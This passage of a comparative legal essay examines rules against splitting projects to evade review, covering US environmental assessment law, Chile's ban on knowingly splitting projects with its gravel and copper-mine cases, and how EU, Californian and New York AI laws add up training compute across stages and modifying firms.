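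Interior also kept some procedures as regulations, including a new one that lets its bureaus apply several categorical exclusions to one action made up of smaller actions. The Ninth Circuit had refused to let the Forest Service do this in the Inyo gold-drilling case. That ruling concerned another department's rules, so it does not automatically invalidate Interior's, but the same objection applies. Officials must still check for extraordinary circumstances that rule out an exclusion, such as highly uncertain and potentially significant effects. How much this check protects against splitting will depend on whether they apply it to the combined action or to each piece.

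The Agriculture Department, which includes the Forest Service, has also rewritten its procedures. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, objected that the department had adopted "an inappropriate approach to segmentation and connected actions". The three highway conditions still apply, so the rules against splitting are now clearer for motorways than for mines.

Congress also amended NEPA in 2023 and July 2025, but did not define where a project ends. The 2023 amendments call for a single document when one proposed action needs decisions from several federal agencies, which helps if everyone agrees that there is one action. They also limit an impact statement to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for an exceptionally complex project, and the shorter assessment to one year and 75 pages. The page limits may slightly encourage splitting, because an agency would have 300 pages in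 total to review four pipeline upgrades in separate assessments, but only 75 to review them in one. The 2025 amendment lets developers pay a fee for faster deadlines.

### Delay and lack of power

Kavanaugh cited delay as a practical reason for a narrower review. The Board had approved the railway in December 2021, and three and a half years later construction had not begun. He argued that agencies afraid of lawsuits write ever longer statements, that opponents use NEPA to block even wind and solar farms, and that the result is fewer and more expensive railways, homes and power lines. The Cato Supreme Court Review's article on the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), also counts the economic burden of an overextended NEPA among the leading reasons for the decision.

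The railway's delay cannot be used to estimate how much time a joint review would add, because the Board had already estimated the number of wells and the emissions from the oil. Much of the delay came from the lawsuit and the annulment. The Court addressed that problem separately by telling judges to annul fewer approvals, and it could have done so without excusing agencies from studying related projects.

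The Board's lack of power is the stronger argument. If it had to approve the railway whatever happened to the oil, a chapter on refinery pollution in Louisiana could not have affected its decision. The chapter would have informed the public, but a railway agency would have had to study an industry it knows little about. The authorities that license wells and refineries are better placed to study that industry, and they can refuse permission or attach conditions.

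The main difficulty is that those authorities review the oilfield one piece at a time. An official who licenses a single well can find, perhaps correctly, that one more well makes little difference. Some wells on federal land may qualify for the exclusion for works of less than five acres. The railway's approval was the only decision that affected the whole field, so it was a natural place to add up the effects. The argument about power is a reason for the railway Board not to do this, but unless Congress or the states give the task to someone else, nobody examines the total.

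The argument is also weaker when an agency counts the gains from projects whose harm it leaves out. The Board approved the railway for its transport and economic benefits, and Kavanaugh wrote that it would bring significant development and jobs to the basin. Many of those jobs would depend on selling more oil. The Board's defenders can answer that its statute let it consider the economic gains but not the harm from the oil. That is a reasonable defence of the Board, but it is less convincing as a defence of the statute. FERC cannot give the same answer for the Texas pipeline, because the court found that it could have regulated the whole line.

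## Chile: a statutory ban on deliberate splitting

European and American law mostly sets out what authorities must assess. Chilean law also forbids developers from knowingly splitting their projects, and those who do can be fined. The ban is in Article 11 bis of Law 19.300, the country's environmental framework law. It came with a 2010 reform that also created an environment ministry, an agency to run assessments and a superintendency to enforce the rules (Campusano and Claussen, 2026). Specialised environmental tribunals followed two years later.

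### What Article 11 bis forbids

A project on Chile's statutory list must go through one of two forms of assessment before work starts. A developer who expects no significant effects files a declaration, which the agency has to approve if it is complete and the project complies with environmental rules. A developer who expects significant effects must file a full study that includes measures to reduce, repair or compensate for the harm.

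The article forbids "proponentes", the people or companies that propose projects, from knowingly ("a sabiendas") dividing a project to keep it out of the assessment system or to change the form of assessment. Developers who want to stay out of the system usually hold each part below a threshold. Those who want to change the form might file three declarations for works that together would need a full study. In Chile, it is no defence that each part was assessed separately if the developer split the project to get the lighter form of assessment, although separate assessment usually satisfies English judges.

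The ban does not apply if the developer shows that the project will be carried out in stages. The implementing regulation requires a developer planning stages to say so in the declaration or study and to briefly describe each stage, including its purpose, works, estimated duration and the circumstances on which it depends. When a later stage modifies an existing project, Article 11 ter of the law requires the assessment to count the impacts of both.

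The exception for staged projects is sensible because a developer with an honest reason for building in stages loses little by announcing the second stage, and officials learn that it is coming. But the law does not define "stage". A tribunal accepted the exception for a Santiago shopping centre whose first declaration covered only demolition, excavation and shoring up the site, with the building itself as the second stage.

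Recent reforms have not changed the article's wording. The First Environmental Tribunal quoted it, including the word "knowingly", on 20 February 2026 in *Comunidad Indígena Atacameña de Peine con Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental* (Alfaro, 2026). A 2025 law on other kinds of permit (Diario Oficial, 2025) does not cover permits handled entirely within the environmental assessment system.

### How the superintendency enforces it

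The superintendency investigates and brings charges. According to an internal memorandum of 2020, which Hernández Riera discusses in *Fraccionamiento de proyectos* (2024), it must establish three things:

1. The parts form a single project.
2. Dividing them was capable of avoiding assessment, or the correct form of it, for good.
3. The developer divided them knowingly.

The words "for good" in the second element matter a lot for phased projects. If only a later stage would take the project over the threshold, the superintendency does not treat the current stage as splitting, because the developer can still submit the project properly when it reaches that later stage. On this view, a developer who files for the first 45 of 90 hectares has not yet broken the ban.

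Before ordering a developer to submit the project properly, the superintendency must get a report from the assessment agency. The report is not binding, but the superintendency must explain why it accepts or rejects the agency's view. A developer can receive both the order and a separate fine.

The maximum fine for the most serious class of offence is 10,000 annual tax units, according to the Superintendencia del Medio Ambiente's *Boletín Jurisprudencial* (2025), a digest of court rulings. The unit rises with inflation and is worth somewhat under 1,000 US dollars, so the maximum is around nine million dollars. The superintendency can also close a site or revoke its environmental permit. It has put splitting in the most serious class when it thought the whole project would have significant effects, and one class lower otherwise. Fines can be far smaller than the maximum. A rubbish dump on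 the coast near Valparaíso paid 32 units for evading assessment, though nobody had accused it of splitting.

Malicious splitting has recently become a crime as well. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the same evidence could justify a fine but not a conviction.

### Five enquiries about one gravel field

A group of companies in Villarrica, in southern Chile, dug gravel on an estate that its owner had divided into 68 lots. Gravel extraction there needed an environmental assessment if it exceeded 100,000 cubic metres in total or covered more than 5 hectares. Developers can ask the assessment agency in advance whether a project needs an assessment. The Superintendencia del Medio Ambiente's statement of charges, *Formula cargos que indica a Constructora Donimo Limitada* (2020), lists five such enquiries that the agency received about the estate between 2013 and 2019.

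| Filed | Applicant | Volume (m³) | Area (hectares) | Assessment needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Construction company | 60,000 | 4 | No |
| April 2017 | Construction and gravel company | 95,000 | 4 | No, then yes |
| August 2017 | Private owner of two lots | 14,000 | 1 | No |
| July 2018 | Transport company | 34,500 | 4 | Yes |
| November 2019 | Private individual | 80,808 | 1 | Yes |

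Every enquiry was below both limits, but the five volumes total more than 284,000 cubic metres. The same man represented all three companies and the property company that owned the land in every case but the third.

The agency caught the problem fairly early, withdrawing its clearance for the second pit in November 2017. The applicant had not mentioned the first pit, and the two pits' volumes, 60,000 and 95,000 cubic metres, together exceeded the limit. The agency relied on a rule that counts earlier unassessed works together with a change to them, regardless of what the developer knew. When officials visited in August 2018, they found about 11 hectares of continuous workings.

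The digging continued regardless. In October 2019 the property company applied to extract another 576,000 cubic metres and acknowledged that past extraction had exceeded both limits. Officials saw loaded lorries leaving the site while that application was still under assessment.

In April 2025 the Third Environmental Tribunal upheld the finding of splitting against four companies. It found a single project because the extraction was continuous, the lots were close together or adjoining, and gravel from some lots went to crushers on others. The tribunal said that knowledge is normally proved by circumstantial evidence. It inferred a plan because the digging moved across one area in sequence and different companies with the same legal representative made a series of filings. Even by the most cautious estimates, the total was above the limits.

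Some of the companies had not dug any gravel, but the tribunal held them liable because they had filed papers that made the pits look separate. This approach deals with related companies much better than Ireland's old forestry rule. The tribunal cancelled the penalty against the companies' representative, who had acted for them and not in his own name.

Enforcement was slow. The municipality complained in February 2017, the Superintendencia del Medio Ambiente brought charges three and a half years later, and the tribunal ruled more than eight years after the complaint. Appeals to the Supreme Court were still pending when the superintendency published its digest in October 2025.

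### Two applications for one copper mine

In March 2023 the company that runs the Zaldívar copper mine, in the northern desert, filed a declaration for changes that would keep the mine open until May 2025. That June it filed a full study for an extension from June 2025 to 2051. An indigenous community from Peine argued that the company had split one project. The two applications had the same owner, mine and purpose. The community feared for an aquifer that supplied the mine with water.

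The First Environmental Tribunal found no splitting in its February 2026 ruling. The declaration covered limited works, such as raising the height of two existing installations and enlarging a landfill, which were useful whether or not the long extension went ahead. The two projects would not run at the same time. Most importantly, the full study took the smaller project as its starting point and counted the effects of both. The tribunal therefore saw no sign that the company wanted a lighter assessment, even though the filing dates were close.

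The reasoning about the full study is convincing, because a company trying to hide the combined effects would be unlikely to put them in the stricter document. The argument from timing is weaker. The tribunal treated the two extensions as separate partly because the short one ended in the month before the long one began, but the same dates could equally suggest that the first was meant to keep the mine open until the second was ready. The community had nobody to make this argument at the hearing, because its lawyer had resigned the day before.

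Common ownership did not decide either case. In a dispute over two mining companies' projects, the Second Environmental Tribunal stated that corporate links and shared paperwork do not settle whether works are one project, and it gave more weight to whether the works depend on each other. Ownership seems more useful as evidence of what a developer knew, because someone who represents three applicants almost certainly knows about all three applications.

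### Should intention matter?

Chilean lawyers disagree about what "knowingly" requires. Leiva (2013) argues in *A propósito de Hidroaysén* that it requires a special intent to defraud. Bermúdez would let the authorities presume intent when a developer has not announced that the project will proceed in stages. A presidential commission that sat in 2015 and 2016 wanted to delete the word so that the ban would also cover careless splitting. It thought intent was practically impossible to prove, particularly for a superintendency without strong powers to search for evidence.

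Hernández Riera's article deals first with what the superintendency must prove, and to what standard. He accepts that it must prove intention, but thinks critics of this requirement confuse what has to be proved with how certain the proof must be. In his view, it is enough that intention is more likely than not, since it would be irrational for an official to prefer the less likely explanation. Board minutes, advertising, contracts and messages to consultants can all help to show intention. Other writers want clearer proof because the consequence is a penalty. The gravel case, decided after he wrote, supports him to the extent that the tribunal accepted an inference from filings and the pattern of digging.

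But two investigations he describes support the commission's worry. One concerned two tourist developments near a lake and a boat service on it, and the other concerned three wind farms and two power lines. In both, the superintendency charged the developers, alleging that the parts formed a single project with significant effects and should have had one full study. All the lake projects and four of the five energy projects had only declarations. The superintendency dropped the accusation of splitting in both cases because it could not prove intention, and concluded that the energy projects had been divided involuntarily.

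Hernández Riera also asks whether the assessment agency can act before any offence has occurred. The agency has often told the tribunals that only the superintendency can deal with splitting. The Supreme Court took a middle position in 2023, holding that an agency that sees signs of splitting should suspend the assessment and refer the file to the superintendency. Hernández Riera thinks this referral is pointless, because if the superintendency fails to prove intention, the agency gets back an application that still omits part of the project and will very probably have to reject it. He would have the agency refuse any application that does not describe the whole project, whether or not the omission was deliberate. The agency already has the applicant's description and the records of neighbouring projects, although it cannot order inspections or summon witnesses.

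### What each test costs

A test based on the works themselves, like the European court's test of proximity, similarity and interaction, produces different errors from a test based on intention. Nobody has measured how often either test is wrong, but a hypothetical example can show the pattern. Suppose developers split each of ten housing schemes in two, four to avoid a full study and six because the banks will finance only half at a time. The authorities can prove intention in two of the four schemes split to avoid a study.

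| | Intention | The works |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate splits caught | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Deliberate splits missed | 2 | 0 |
| Honest phasing caught | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Schemes never assessed as a whole | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The table makes both tests look more accurate than they are. Judges disagree about which works form one project, so a works test would miss some evasion. An intention test can also catch honest developers. A family quarry that opened one pit after another as orders came in would leave much the same evidence as the gravel companies, except perhaps for the changing company names and the failure to mention the earlier enquiry.

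How serious it is to catch honest phasing depends on the consequences for the developers. If the six developers have to include the second half in a study, they lose time and money, and some may have to describe houses they have not yet designed, but the public benefits. If they face a fine of up to nine million dollars or a criminal charge, it is only fair to require proof of intention. The law should probably look at the works themselves when deciding what needs assessing, and consider intention only when deciding whom to punish.

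Article 11 bis requires the same proof of knowledge to order a developer to submit a split project for assessment as to fine the developer. A developer who splits a project unknowingly therefore avoids both the study and the fine. The superintendency has partly got round this by using the separate offence of operating without any assessment, which does not require intent. In 2022 it charged a group of property companies with that offence, treating several housing projects and their infrastructure as one project.

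According to Hernández Riera, this route is unavailable when some of the parts have been assessed, or when all of them have been assessed but only through a declaration, the lighter form of assessment. The second case covers the lake developments, since each had an approved declaration. His proposal for the agency would prevent such cases only if an official noticed that the parts were connected while at least one application was still open.

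## AI laws: counting computation spread over several training stages

In Chile, a splitting case depends on what the developer knew, and in Europe, on which works belong together. Under AI laws with a size threshold, it depends mainly on the total training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

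Pre-training, usually the biggest stage of training, teaches a model general skills from a huge body of text or images. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, selected set of material. The original developer may fine-tune a model several times, and so may other companies that have obtained it. A law with a compute threshold therefore needs a rule for which stages count and toward whose total.

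### Why laws use compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using training compute as the measure. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the computers, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them.

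The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

| Training compute | Status | Main duties of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Normally a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
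| More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | The same, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft |

The upper figure is in Article 51 of the Act, which refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

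The lower figure had been 10^22 in the draft that the European Commission's AI Office released for comment in April 2025. The Commission must adjust the upper figure when changes in technology make it necessary, and can do so without a new act of parliament. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gives the upper figure as 10^25.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

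### What the EU count includes

The Act's preamble says that the cumulative amount covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An annex applies the rule to particular kinds of work:

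| Computation | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
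| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation behind all 100. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the draft, asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count because developers cannot isolate the computation behind the portion they use. Counting the discarded samples too avoids at least that difficulty.

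The different treatment of reused weights and distillation is harder to justify. In both cases the new model benefits from earlier training, but the computation used in that training counts only when the weights are reused. The annex contains no explanation. One possible reason is that a single model can be distilled into many small ones, and adding all of its training computation to each one's total would put small models over the threshold.

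The most important rule for a company that trains in stages is the guidelines' definition of a model. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider later does to it, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model. Suppose a company trains a model in four rounds of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each round is below the threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must treat the model as posing systemic risk. The rule has no look-back period, so all four rounds count whether they are a month or two years apart. The company's reason for dividing the work doesn't matter either.

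Under the draft approach in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a company that modified its own model heavily enough would have created a "distinct model". The final text dropped this idea for modifications by the same provider.

The guidelines and the preamble may conflict over whether training after release counts. Suppose a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 a year later. Under the guidelines, providers should track compute throughout the model's life, so the company would have to notify the Commission when the total passed 10^25. But it could argue that the preamble's words "prior to deployment" mean the count stops at release. That argument is not absurd, but the Commission's reading makes more sense, since later training can make a model just as dangerous as earlier training.

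### Estimating the total and notifying the Commission

The European Commission describes two ways of estimating training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Compute, C, can be estimated from the hardware as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds for which they ran, H the most operations each chip can perform per second, and U the share of that maximum it achieved. It can also be estimated from the model. For many language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

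An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. If a company reports 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty, but the guidelines contain no instructions on how to treat a model whose margin of error includes the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, companies are expected to estimate their total computation before pre-training begins, since they reserve computers well in advance. A company that plans 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^24 of fine-tuning should notify the Commission before pre-training, because together they exceed the threshold of 10^25. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to monitor its use and notify the Commission later if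 plans change. The Irish authorities learned about the peat bog at Clonfinane much later in the process, when extraction had already passed 50 hectares.

It is less clear what a company should do about a second stage it has only discussed. The guidelines require it to notify if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues proposed that notification be due when a company commits resources to pre-training, but thought the required degree of certainty needed more clarification. A company that has budgeted for further training is in a different position from one whose engineers merely hope for it, even though both could honestly give the same estimate for the first stage.

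The provider may also argue that its model, despite its size, does not pose systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has risks to manage.

### When another company modifies the model

The guidelines apply a separate rule to a company that modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

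The rule uses a fraction because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. If the modifying company does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. These fixed limits are usually stricter than the real fraction, so the company has some reason to find out the original figure.

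A new provider of an ordinary model only has to document its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider takes on all the duties. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to qualify. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

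The fraction and the 10^25 threshold do not fit together perfectly:

| Original model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Share of original | New total (FLOP) | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | 3.6 × 10^25 | Normally no |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | 4.2 × 10^25 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 30% | 1.04 × 10^25 | Normally no |
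| 8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 40% | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes, and apparently with systemic-risk duties |

In the last row, the new provider started from existing weights, so the annex seems to require it to count the computation behind them, which brings the total above 10^25. The third row is awkward because the model has passed 10^25, but normally neither company has to assess systemic risk, since the original provider stopped at 8 × 10^24 and the modifier is below one third. In the first row, the original provider has at least assessed the model before the change.

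For a single modification, the gap is fairly narrow. It affects only original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to anything smaller leaves the total at or below the threshold.

The AI Office had noticed this problem and proposed a solution in its draft. A modifier would have had systemic-risk duties if the compute used for the original model and for the modification added up to more than 10^25 floating-point operations, provided that the modifier knew or should have known the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks. The section on modifiers in the final version does not include this rule.

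*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* had opposed adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. It argued that a small firm could fine-tune a model just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, using very little compute, and become responsible for the whole model, and that firms might avoid minor safety fixes to stay under the threshold. The response also pointed out that developers would have to disclose their compute to the authorities but not to the firms that modify their models.

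The objection about small firms is a good one, and much the same as the complaint of the last developer to apply under Austria's rule. The objection about missing information is weaker, because the draft exempted modifiers who could not be expected to know the figure. A compromise might have been to add the two amounts only when the modification exceeded some minimum share of the original, such as 5%.

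### Successive modifications

The guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's successive changes are added together. Suppose a company fine-tunes another firm's model three times, each time with 15% of the original compute. Each round is well below the one-third threshold, but the total of 45% exceeds it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes this gap and advises companies to keep a running total anyway, because the Act and the guidelines strongly emphasize cumulative compute and a model's whole life.

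Adding together the compute from each training round seems the better reading. The legal test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indicator, so three rounds of training should count as much as one long round with the same effect. But a company could reasonably argue that each round counts separately, because the text refers to the compute used for "the modification". The Commission could clarify in one sentence whether rounds should be added together.

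A chain of different companies is harder to deal with. If one firm modifies a model and a second firm modifies it again, the second firm needs to know whether "the original model" means the model that the first developer released or the version that the second firm received. The guidelines do not settle this either, and the second firm may know little about what the first firm did.

### Designating models below the threshold

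The Commission can also designate a model whose compute is below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which begin with the number of parameters (weights), the quality or size of the training data, and the compute.

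The power makes the 10^25 threshold less absolute than Ireland's old peat limits, below which officials could not require an EIA. The power could cover the model in the third row above, although the Commission would first have to decide which company was its provider. Somebody would also have to notice the model, since the provider of a model below the threshold does not have to notify anyone. A designated provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months.

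If a provider failed to notify the Commission that its model was above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. In that case, the provider's duties date back to when the model met the condition.

### California and New York

American laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. The figure first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have put the same figure into state law, with a separate rule for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

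California then passed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations, must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

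SB 53 has its own aggregation rule, which adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) A company that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

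California's rule is stronger than Europe's in one respect, because the legislature put later modifications in the statute itself rather than leaving them to guidance. But it is much less detailed, as it does not mention synthetic data or distillation, or define a "material" modification.

California's law is also unclear about models trained by more than one company. If one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the definition of a frontier model could cover the resulting model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and on a natural reading neither company qualifies. California has no equivalent of the one-third rule for deciding which company is responsible.

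New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The EU's count mostly leaves out distillation.

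Several of these rules address gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in early 2025 in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They were concerned about techniques that preserve or improve a model's capabilities while using less training compute, and wanted the legal totals to account for fine-tuning and for earlier models that a developer reuses. California's statute and the EU guidelines now count fine-tuning by the developer. The EU annex expressly counts the computation behind reused weights, while California's statute refers only to modifications of a "preceding foundation model". Both are least clear about how to treat a second company.

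### Checking the figures

A rule for adding up training stages depends on the figures that companies supply. Erben and colleagues say a regulator has to check the amount of computation a company declares and make sure the company has declared all its training runs. To check the amount, they suggest comparing the hardware estimate with the one based on the model's size. Possible ways to make sure that all runs are declared include monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

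An example in the guidelines' annex shows why it is useful to compare the two estimates. One model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of chip time. Assuming that the chips ran at half their maximum speed, the European Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens of text for the formula based on parameters and tokens to give the same figure. That is three times the largest amount the annex gives for any other model. Either the chips ran much more slowly than assumed or some of the hours went on other work, but a regulator who received only the hardware estimate would have no reason to check.

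Staged training makes the second task harder. Data centre records can show that a company used thousands of chips in March and again in September, but not necessarily whether both runs trained the same model. To establish that, the regulator would need the company's own records of which weights each run started from.

The study was based on limited evidence. Among the developers of recent reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had published details of how it trained its models and divided its compute, so Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They added that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

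### A weakening measure

The main objection to all these rules, which Erben and colleagues accept, is that training compute no longer predicts a model's capabilities as well as it once did. Most improvement used to come from pre-training, but newer models also gain from computation used while answering a question. This computation is not training, so it does not count towards any of the thresholds. Better algorithms also produce the same capabilities with less compute. Frequent updates make it difficult to tell a new model from a modified old one, which directly affects how compute is counted across training stages.

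How these changes should affect the threshold depends on its aim. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but if it is to catch only the leading models, growing computer power is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and would set the threshold to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The response *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* recommended that the EU move the threshold to 10^26 soon and let companies use capability tests as an alternative to compute.

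Defenders of the thresholds reply that compute only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. The AI Office called it an imperfect proxy but the best available measure for legal certainty, because benchmarks were not yet mature enough. A threshold that catches a few harmless models is tolerable if their providers can argue that they are harmless, and the power to designate smaller models lets regulators include some of the risky ones it misses.

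That reply works better for the EU's duty to notify than for the duties that come with it. Sending the Commission an estimate takes little effort, but a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations must also test the model and manage its risks while waiting for an answer. California's duties are lighter, but it gives developers no comparable procedure for showing that a model above 10^26 operations is harmless. Neither a rebuttal nor a more careful count of training computation helps with a model that becomes more capable because its users let it compute for longer.

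## A staged AI training programme under the environmental tests

Suppose a hypothetical model is trained in three stages, using 6 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each stage on its own is below the European limit of 10^25 FLOP. The total is still just under the limit after two stages, at 9 × 10^24, but the third stage raises it to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the limit.

Testing this model against environmental law is a thought experiment, not a published proposal. The closest published idea is in Pistillo and Villalobos (2025). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes a developer with a model below the limit, who would be covered by the law if it trained a bigger model from scratch but might not be if it kept training the old one. Pistillo and Villalobos would count further training once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether "in one instance or in the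 aggregate", so a developer could not avoid the rule by training in instalments.

The 15% threshold comes from machine-learning results. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and in the formula used, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. Cutting the loss by 2%, the smallest change that could be told from noise, therefore takes 14.4% more compute, which is rounded up to 15%. In the invented example, the second stage adds 50% to what came before and the third adds 22%, so both would count.

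### What the present rules count

Under the EU guidelines, the result depends on who carries out each stage:

| First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Who must notify the Commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | The developer |
| Developer | Developer | Affiliate, on the developer's behalf | The developer |
| Developer | Developer | Affiliate, for itself | Unclear, perhaps nobody |
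| Developer | Unrelated firm | The same unrelated firm | The unrelated firm |
| Developer | Developer | Unrelated firm | Normally nobody |
| Developer | Unrelated firm | Another unrelated firm | Normally nobody |

In the fourth row, the unrelated firm becomes a provider at the second stage because it adds half the original compute, which exceeds the one-third limit for modifiers. Its own later training then counts too. In the fifth row, the same amount of training falls outside the rule because the model changes hands one stage later. The result in the last row is the same whether "the original model" means the first developer's version or the one that the last firm received. The third stage uses 22% of the second version's compute and exactly one third of the first's, and the rule requires more than a third.

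The affiliate is harder to classify because the European Commission decides case by case whether the original provider or somebody else has modified a model. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor, so an affiliate that works on weights its parent controls probably counts as the parent, but one that receives a copy and sells the result under its own name may not.

California's limit is ten times higher, so suppose each stage were ten times larger. A single developer that trained every stage would be covered. But the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, treats affiliates inconsistently. It adds their revenue together to decide whether a developer is large, but has no such rule for compute. If a parent company trains the first two stages and its subsidiary trains the third, the result is a frontier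 model, yet on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. A court might well treat the subsidiary's computers as the parent's. Italy's cap on oil exploration applied to the whole corporate group, so this question did not arise.

The gap would be easy to close. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027. New York may need the same correction, since its amended law copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

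### What the environmental tests would count

If the developer always carries out the first two stages and only the party carrying out the third varies, would each environmental rule count all three stages together?

| Rule | Third stage by the developer | By an affiliate | By an unrelated firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European factors, from Madrid's ring road | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| English factors, from the Canterbury housing case | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
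| Independent utility | Only if the earlier model had little use | The same | The same |
| Cumulative assessment | No, it considers joint effects instead | The same | The same |
| Ireland's three-year look-back | Yes, within three years | Yes, if the developer paid for the work | No |
| Austria's 25% formula | No | No | No |
| Chile's ban on knowing splitting | Only if deliberate and unannounced | The same | Only if the firms planned it together |

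For a single developer, none of these rules works better than adding the stages together. Applying the European factors gives the same answer but takes more work. Proximity matters little for computers, but the stages interact completely, because each one changes the weights left by the last. The English factors place more emphasis on ownership and on whether a part can stand alone. A firm that downloads a finished model and trains it further is rather like the Irish cheese factory, which needed milk but did not have to treat dairy farming as part of its project.

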